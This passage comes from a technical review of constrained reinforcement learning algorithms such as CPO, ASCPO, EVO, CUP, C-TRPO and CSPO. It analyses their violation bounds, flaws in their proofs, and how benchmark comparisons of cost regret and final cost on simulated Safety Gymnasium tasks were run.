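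Because of the square root, errors in the variance matter more when the standard deviation is small. If the true variance is zero, estimating it as 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 0.1. A full upper bound must add the error term to the surrogate for M₂ and subtract it from the surrogate for J_C that appears under the root.

OffTRC reuses data from older policies, so it needs fewer new samples, but this makes the surrogate less accurate. If an earlier policy, π_old, collected the data, CPO's derivation still works with d^π_old in place of the current policy's visitation distribution. The error term keeps its form, but TV(s) now compares the new policy with π_old, and the states come from the old data. As the update gets smaller, ε still shrinks, but the distance to π_old does not. The error is therefore proportional to the size of the update instead of its square, so a surrogate built from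 old data can have the wrong gradient.

In the crossing example, suppose the current policy has p = q = 0.1 and the data come from an older policy with p = q = 0.05. Raising both probabilities to 0.11 increases the cost return by 0.0165. The surrogate predicts an increase of 0.0158 using data from the current policy, but only 0.0122 using the old data, even with exact advantages. With a step ten times smaller, the prediction from the old data is still 23% too low, because the old policy visited the dangerous state about half as often. OffTRC limits this problem by modifying the surrogates and adjusting the trust region so that the policy stays close to the stored data.

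### Limiting the largest cost of any step

A limit on a run's total cost can still permit one very costly step. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), introduces ASCPO, which keeps the largest single-step cost in a run below a limit, with a stated probability.

ASCPO also adds a variable to the state, in this case the largest cost so far, so that it can express the maximum as a sum. The new cost of each step is the amount by which the step raises that maximum. For example, costs of 1, 3, 2 and 5 raise it by 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to 5. The largest cost in an episode is therefore the undiscounted sum of the new costs, and a surrogate can estimate its mean. SCPO, an earlier algorithm from the same group, limits only this mean.

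ASCPO instead requires

mean + k × variance ≤ w,

where w is the limit on each step's cost. Cantelli's inequality again gives the confidence. With a margin of k times the variance V, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 1/(1 + k²V). Zhao and colleagues replace V with ψ, the smallest variance that any policy can have, so the stated confidence is

1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1).

The guarantee is therefore weaker for more consistent policies, because the margin shrinks in proportion to the variance while typical deviations shrink only with its square root. With k = 10, a variance of 0.09 gives a confidence of 90%, but a variance of 0.01 gives only 50%. If some policy has a constant largest cost, like that of the warehouse robot that never leaves the floor, ψ is zero and the guaranteed confidence is zero for every k. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid this, since k = 3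 would then give 90% in every case.

ASCPO bounds the variance in two parts. One is the average variance among episodes that begin in the same state, and the other is the variance between the averages for different starting states. If half of the starting states always lead to a largest cost of 2 and the other half to 4, the first part is zero and the second is 1. Separate bounds limit how much each part can change after an update, and the algorithm's constraint adds both bounds to the bound on the mean.

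Unlike CPO, the theoretical version of ASCPO keeps all its error terms in the constraint, which makes it a certified update, but it has the same practical difficulty as CPO's. The error term for the mean grows roughly with the square of the episode length. The variance bounds, like TRPO's theorem, depend on the largest KL divergence in any state, which cannot be measured from samples.

The variance bound also does not equal the current variance when the policy stays the same. For each step of the episode, it adds twice the largest variance of the action values in any state. If that largest variance is 0.001 at every step, a 1,000-step episode adds 2 to the bound before it is multiplied by k. ASCPO's constraint can therefore reject a feasible policy even when the update does not change it.

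The proof has another problem in its last step. Zhao and colleagues derive the variance bounds for γ below 1 and then let γ approach 1, because the largest cost is an undiscounted sum. The bounds contain the factor (γ − γ^H)/(1 − γ)², where H is the number of steps, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The paper replaces this factor with a multiple of H(1 − H), which is negative for H above 1, so the bound falls as the policy changes more. Bounding the undiscounted sum directly gives H(H − 1) for the variance between starting states, which is the printed factor with the opposite sign. The high-probability theorem can probably be repaired, but the printed proof does not establish it.

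Zhao and colleagues present ASCPO as the first policy optimisation method to guarantee state-wise safety with high probability without knowledge of the environment's dynamics. Sampling avoids the need for a model of the dynamics, but calculating a numerical confidence level requires a positive lower bound on ψ, which depends on the dynamics.

### Fitting the tail

If the standard deviation describes rare costs poorly, an algorithm can fit a distribution to the tail directly. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVO, which does this. EVO relies on the result from extreme value theory that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which samples exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale parameter and a shape parameter that sets how heavy the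 tail is.

EVO uses the average cost as its threshold and fits the distribution to the excesses above it by maximum likelihood. Suppose 40% of runs cost more than the average, and the fit has a scale of 5 and a shape of 0.2. To leave only 2% of all runs above the limit, EVO needs the 95th percentile of the excesses, because 5% of 40% is 2%. This tail quantile is

z = (5/0.2) × (0.05^(−0.2) − 1) ≈ 20.5.

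With an average cost of 10, the limit must therefore be at least 30.5. EVO adds z to CPO's constraint:

J_C(π_k) + E[Ā_C(s)]/(1 − γ) + z ≤ b.

The theorem applies to high thresholds, but the average is a low one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together, but on their training data the fitted distribution matched the tail better than a normal distribution did.

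Their violation theorem gives

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b − z + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(s)],

and they describe it as tighter than CPO's bound. The last term is CPO's error term, unchanged. The proof takes CPO's bound and inserts a constraint with the limit b − z, so the improvement comes entirely from a stricter limit. As with the fixed margin described earlier, the surrogate itself is no more accurate.

The paper's guarantee of zero violation follows from the same argument with a larger margin, with z equal to the entire error term. As shown earlier, a margin that large can exceed the largest possible cost return.

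EVO therefore contributes a way to choose the margin. The margin grows when the recorded costs have a heavier tail. In an ablation, a constant quantile satisfied the constraint but earned less reward. During each update, z is a fixed number from past data, so it does not help the algorithm compare candidate policies. The printed solver omits z when it calculates the current excess over the limit. This is probably a misprint, because implementing the solver as printed would give ordinary CPO.

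According to a second theorem, EVO estimates the tail quantile with less variance than quantile regression, which uses all the runs. The comparison assumes the same number of samples for both methods, but EVO's fit uses only runs above the average. In the example with 40% of runs above the average, the theorem's formula gives EVO 61% less variance. Counting only that 40% as EVO's samples reduces the advantage to about 3%.

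To obtain more samples, EVO reuses costs from older policies and multiplies each cost by the ratio of new to old action probabilities. If the ratio is correct for the whole run, this preserves the average cost but not the quantiles. For example, if every run costs 10 under both policies and two runs have ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, their adjusted costs are 5 and 15, so the fitted distribution has a tail that the real costs do not. Weighting each run in the likelihood and leaving its cost unchanged would avoid this error.

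## Comparing violations observed during training

CPO's worst-case bound on constraint violation is often larger than any cost the agent could incur, so it is little help in predicting how far CPO will exceed a limit in practice. Experiments can measure this, but most mainly test whether the final policy meets the limit.

### What a fair test records

Suppose two algorithms each produce eight policies under a limit of 25.

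| Run | Cost of each policy, in order | Final cost | Cost regret | Share over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 14, 18, 21, 23, 24, 24, 24 | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 10, 30, 70, 45, 20, 35, 28, 24 | 24 | 83 | 63% |

The final costs are identical, although run B spent most of its training over the limit and once reached nearly three times it. Cost regret and the share of unsafe policies can also rank runs differently. A run with a cost of 26 for six of its eight policies would have a larger unsafe share (75%) than run B, but a regret of only 6.

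Regret also depends on how often the algorithm updates. Halving the batch size doubles the number of policies in the same number of steps and roughly doubles the regret, even if the policies are no worse. Comparisons should therefore use equal batch sizes or divide regret by the number of updates.

If the first policy is already over the limit, some regret is unavoidable, so a test should report where that policy stood relative to the limit. Yang and colleagues noticed that the initial policies of CPO and PCPO were infeasible on two navigation tasks and suggested that the algorithms' approximations were partly responsible. If "initial" means before the first update, this explanation cannot be right, because the approximations affect only the updates.

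Results should come from several runs that differ only in their random seeds, and the spread matters as much as the average. If four runs have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 40, the average is 24, which looks feasible under a limit of 25 even though one run exceeded it. The comparison should also include return, since an agent that does nothing is often safe. When Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, C-TRPO's hopping robot incurred no cost in any of the final episodes but earned a return of 4, while CPO's was just as safe and earned 880.

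### CPO's tests in 2017

Achiam and colleagues used two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a safe region narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and incurs a cost for each bomb it touches. They trained a point mass and a four-legged robot on both tasks and a simple humanoid on Circle. Cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10, with five seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots.

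*Constrained Policy Optimization* mainly compares CPO with a Lagrangian method that uses the same trust region and line search. It reports the better of two learning rates tried for the Lagrangian method's multiplier. This is still one of the better-controlled comparisons in the field, because the two methods differ only in how they obtain the multiplier and in CPO's recovery step.

CPO kept the cost close to the limit on all five combinations, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The Lagrangian method usually ended with a feasible policy but often corrected too much or too little during training. Starting its multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero kept the point mass within the limit but substantially reduced the reward. Fixed penalties were even harder to set. For the four-legged robot in Circle, a penalty coefficient of 1 led to very large costs, and with a coefficient of 5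 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

The results are weak evidence for the theorem. With the experimental settings γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, Proposition 2 allows the true cost return to exceed the limit by about 5,600 ε_C. No policy in Circle can have a true cost return above 200, so the bound does not explain why CPO stayed near the limit.

The conditions were also favourable. Most of the curves show the cost after cost shaping has increased it, so a policy that sits at the limit on the graph has a true cost below that limit. The batches were large too. Those for the four-legged robot contained at least 200 runs per update, ten times as many as Wagner and colleagues used, so its cost estimates were probably much less noisy.

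### Safety Gym and the CUP comparison

In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with costs, in a study of safe exploration. Achiam had led the CPO paper two years earlier. *CSPO* cites the 2019 study as evidence that simpler first-order methods can match or beat methods like CPO on control tasks. Most of the recent tests use Safety Gym's successor, Safety Gymnasium.

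In 2022, Yang and colleagues published a comparison in the CUP paper that seemed to confirm that CPO had fallen behind. They ran six algorithms on five tasks with ten seeds and averaged the results over the last 500 iterations.

| Task | Limit | CPO cost | CUP cost | CPO return | CUP return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 120.8 | 99.1 | 1,030 | 1,744 |
| Hopper | 83 | 76.6 | 80.0 | 876 | 2,026 |
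| Swimmer | 24.5 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 19 | 33 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 327 | 1,067 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 43.6 | 48.2 | 238 | 769 |

CUP met every limit and had the highest return of any method that did. CPO exceeded the limit on three tasks and had much lower returns on all five. FOCOPS came closest to CUP overall, but its cost on Hopper was 102.3, above the limit of 83.

CUP's advantage over CPO may not come from its new bounds, which extend CPO's theory to GAE. CPO used GAE in its experiments, and CUP also differs from CPO in its optimiser and in how it responds to the limit. FOCOPS did nearly as well as CUP with CPO's bound and a first-order optimiser. The optimiser cannot be the whole explanation, though, because PPO with a Lagrange multiplier is also first-order and exceeded the limit on four tasks.

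### C-TRPO's test of ten algorithms

In 2025, Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. Four tasks reward running but penalise high speed, and four involve navigating around hazards. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps on five seeds, with a cost limit of 25 throughout. Unlike the CUP comparison, this one reported cost regret.

| Task | CPO return | C-TRPO return | CPO final cost | C-TRPO final cost | CPO regret | C-TRPO regret |
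|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 | 3,099 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,824 | 2,834 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Humanoid | 5,570 | 5,513 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
| Hopper | 1,696 | 1,669 | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| PointGoal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| PointPush | 0.7 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
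| CarButton | 1.1 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

If each update used 20,000 steps, as in Wagner and colleagues' tests, training would consist of 500 updates. On Ant, CPO's regret would then equal an average excess of 2.6 per policy, and C-TRPO's would equal 0.5.

C-TRPO's lower regret comes mainly from Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where it reduced regret by 82%, 91% and 70%. These are the only tasks where the two algorithms' confidence intervals do not overlap. On PointGoal, PointPush and CarButton, their regrets are within 4% of each other. One possible reason is that training starts from an infeasible policy, as Yang and colleagues saw on an earlier version of PointGoal. Until the policy first becomes feasible, both algorithms may take the same cost-reducing step in most of their updates.

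The final costs are much noisier. On Ant, the interval for CPO's final cost runs from 7.6 to 36.4, so the difference between 25.1 and 18.8 could easily be due to chance. Regret sums the excess over a whole run, which averages out some of this noise, so it is both a more relevant measure of safety and a better one for comparing algorithms.

Milosevic and colleagues classify C-TRPO as probably safe and CPO and CUP as probably unsafe, based on an average over all tasks and seeds that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters. Applying the same kind of average to the eight task scores gives a final cost of about 22 for C-TRPO, 25.5 for CPO and 31 for CUP, which puts CPO half a unit over the limit. Averaging over tasks is a strange way to judge safety, since a low cost on Humanoid does not make a method safe on CarButton, and leaving out the highest quarter discards the worst violations. CPO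 and CUP each ended above the limit on five of the eight tasks, and C-TRPO on three.

CUP's results are hard to reconcile with the 2022 comparison. It ended at 45.2 on PointGoal and 71.5 on CarButton. On Ant, CPO had earned 59% of CUP's return in 2022, but now both ended at 25.1, with returns of 3,107 for CPO and 3,092 for CUP. The tasks, limits and software had all changed, and no experiment separates their effects. But since CUP's advantage disappeared in another implementation, it probably had little to do with CUP's theory.

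P3O, a penalty method that uses clipping instead of enforcing a trust region, had the lowest regret of any method on Ant, 11, and a higher return than C-TRPO. On Humanoid its regret was zero. It did worse on navigation tasks. On RacecarCircle its return was 0.9, compared with about 30 for CPO and C-TRPO, and on CarButton its regret was 12,134, twice CPO's.

### Later tests, and one task in three papers

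In the C3PO paper, Milosevic and colleagues used the same eight tasks, limit, number of seeds and length of training. C3PO's final cost was well below the limit on most tasks (1.2 on Humanoid, for example) but above it on PointGoal (37.9) and CarButton (53.4). These two results fit poorly with the paper's description of C3PO as reliably feasible at convergence. The paper reports final scores and selected training curves, but no table of cost regret.

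*CSPO* compared twelve algorithms on nine tasks, again with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The experiments used OmniSafe, a shared library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. CSPO met the limit on every task, unlike C-TRPO and C3PO in the papers that introduced them, but its return was not always the highest. On HalfCheetah its return was 2,008, while FOCOPS reached 2,871 and also met the limit, with a cost of 20.3.

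These experiments also provide an independent check on C-TRPO. Its final cost was slightly lower than CPO's on Ant (18.0 against 19.6) and Humanoid, and clearly lower on Hopper. On CarButton, CarGoal and PointButton, C-TRPO had a higher cost and a lower return than CPO. This matches the original C-TRPO results, where nearly all of the benefit was outside the harder navigation tasks.

PointGoal appears in all three tests. Each cell in the table gives the final return, then the final cost, with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lag is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

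| Algorithm | C-TRPO paper | C3PO paper | *CSPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 20.4, 28.2 | 20.4, 28.2 | 22.6, 26.9 |
| C-TRPO | 20.9, 29.6 | 19.3, 23.3 | 19.3, 24.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 9.4, 22.5 | 9.4, 22.5 | 21.8, 22.0 |
| C3PO | – | 23.8, 37.9 | – |
| CSPO | – | – | 23.8, 23.7 |

C-TRPO is infeasible on this task in its own paper and feasible in the other two. A different barrier function may explain part of the change, since the first paper used x log x and the C3PO paper describes C-TRPO with a logarithm. PPO-Lag's return more than doubled in *CSPO* at almost the same cost. This difference comes from how two groups ran the same method, yet it is larger than most of the differences these papers report between algorithms. The CPO and PPO-Lag scores are identical in the first two columns, most likely because Milosevic and colleagues reused their earlier runs, so the two columns count as one test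 of those algorithms.

Tuning probably matters too. CSPO's main setting had one value for locomotion and another for navigation. C-TRPO's settings were the same across tasks, but Milosevic and colleagues chose the function x log x because it did better in their experiments. CUP, C-TRPO and CSPO each compared well in the papers that introduced them, and that advantage will probably shrink somewhat when other people run the code.

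*CSPO* also introduced two measures of violations during training. Violation frequency is the share of epochs, after the first 30% of training, in which the average cost exceeds the limit. Time to safety is the number of epochs until a violation ends. CSPO had a low violation frequency and recovered quickly on all tasks. But violation frequency omits early training, when many agents first learn to earn reward and may break the limit most, and it counts an excess of 1 the same as an excess of 50.

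### Results with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO against ten other algorithms on seven tasks, with five seeds and 20 million steps. Because the cost limit was zero, they recorded the share of episodes with no cost. On a harder version of PointGoal, 68% of SB-TRPO's episodes were safe, compared with 86% for CPO and 88% for C-TRPO. But SB-TRPO's return was 2.4, while CPO's was −1.5 and C-TRPO's was −2.5. CPO was safer than SB-TRPO on four tasks and less safe on one, but its return was negative on five of the seven.

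The share of safe episodes does not measure how severe the violations are in the unsafe ones. SB-TRPO's average cost on this task was 18, so the 32% of episodes that were unsafe must have had an average cost of about 56.

Wagner and colleagues also gave the other algorithms a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, these algorithms used the full extra allowance and became much less safe, but their returns did not rise substantially. On the harder tasks, returns rose modestly and safety fell. The scores cover only the last 50 episodes of training, in keeping with the paper's focus on the final policy, so they do not show which method was safest while it learned.

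All the experiments described here, from CPO's to CSPO's, took place in simulation. The C3PO paper mentions fine-tuning language models as a future application.

### Whether a tighter bound reduces violations

None of these experiments answers this question, for most of them because the algorithms leave the error term out of the constraint when they run. A bound ten times tighter would improve CPO's guarantee but would not change its code or its training curves.

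Starting from a feasible policy, CPO and PCPO have the same worst-case violation for the same δ and ε_C, but their results in the 2025 test differed widely. On HalfCheetah, CPO's regret was 14 times PCPO's (1,142 against 81), though PCPO earned less than half as much reward. On RacecarCircle, PCPO's regret was nearly twice CPO's. The optimiser, and how it trades reward for cost, evidently matters far more than the bound the two methods share.

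The C-TRPO paper's test of its return threshold comes closest to separating the effects of the altered trust region and the recovery rule. Adding the threshold made both CPO and C-TRPO safer, but C-TRPO without it still had less regret than CPO with it, so the altered trust region also helps on its own.

But the altered trust region also acts as a safety margin. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where C-TRPO reduced regret most, its final costs were 3 to 6 below CPO's, and its returns were at most 2% lower. CPO might have done just as well with a limit of 20. It might also have done as well with a smaller δ, since C-TRPO takes shorter steps near the limit. The comparison includes neither control, although both would take little compute.

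Without its scaling by the slope of the cost, CSPO becomes a Lagrangian method with a quadratic penalty, much like the algorithm APPO. The *CSPO* paper reports better results than APPO's and treats them as evidence that the scaling works. But APPO is a separate algorithm with its own settings, so running CSPO with the scaling switched off would be a cleaner test.

A direct test of a tighter bound would keep the error term in the constraint and calculate it from two different theorems, with the optimiser, batch size, limit and recovery rule unchanged. At γ = 0.99 both versions would hardly change the policy, so the test would need a lower γ and a problem small enough to calculate ε_C exactly. On the larger benchmarks, researchers could at least record the surrogate's prediction for each update and compare it with the new policy's measured cost. Every algorithm here that uses a surrogate constraint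 already collects the data needed. Dai and colleagues measured these prediction errors on their simple line task, but none of the benchmark comparisons reports them.
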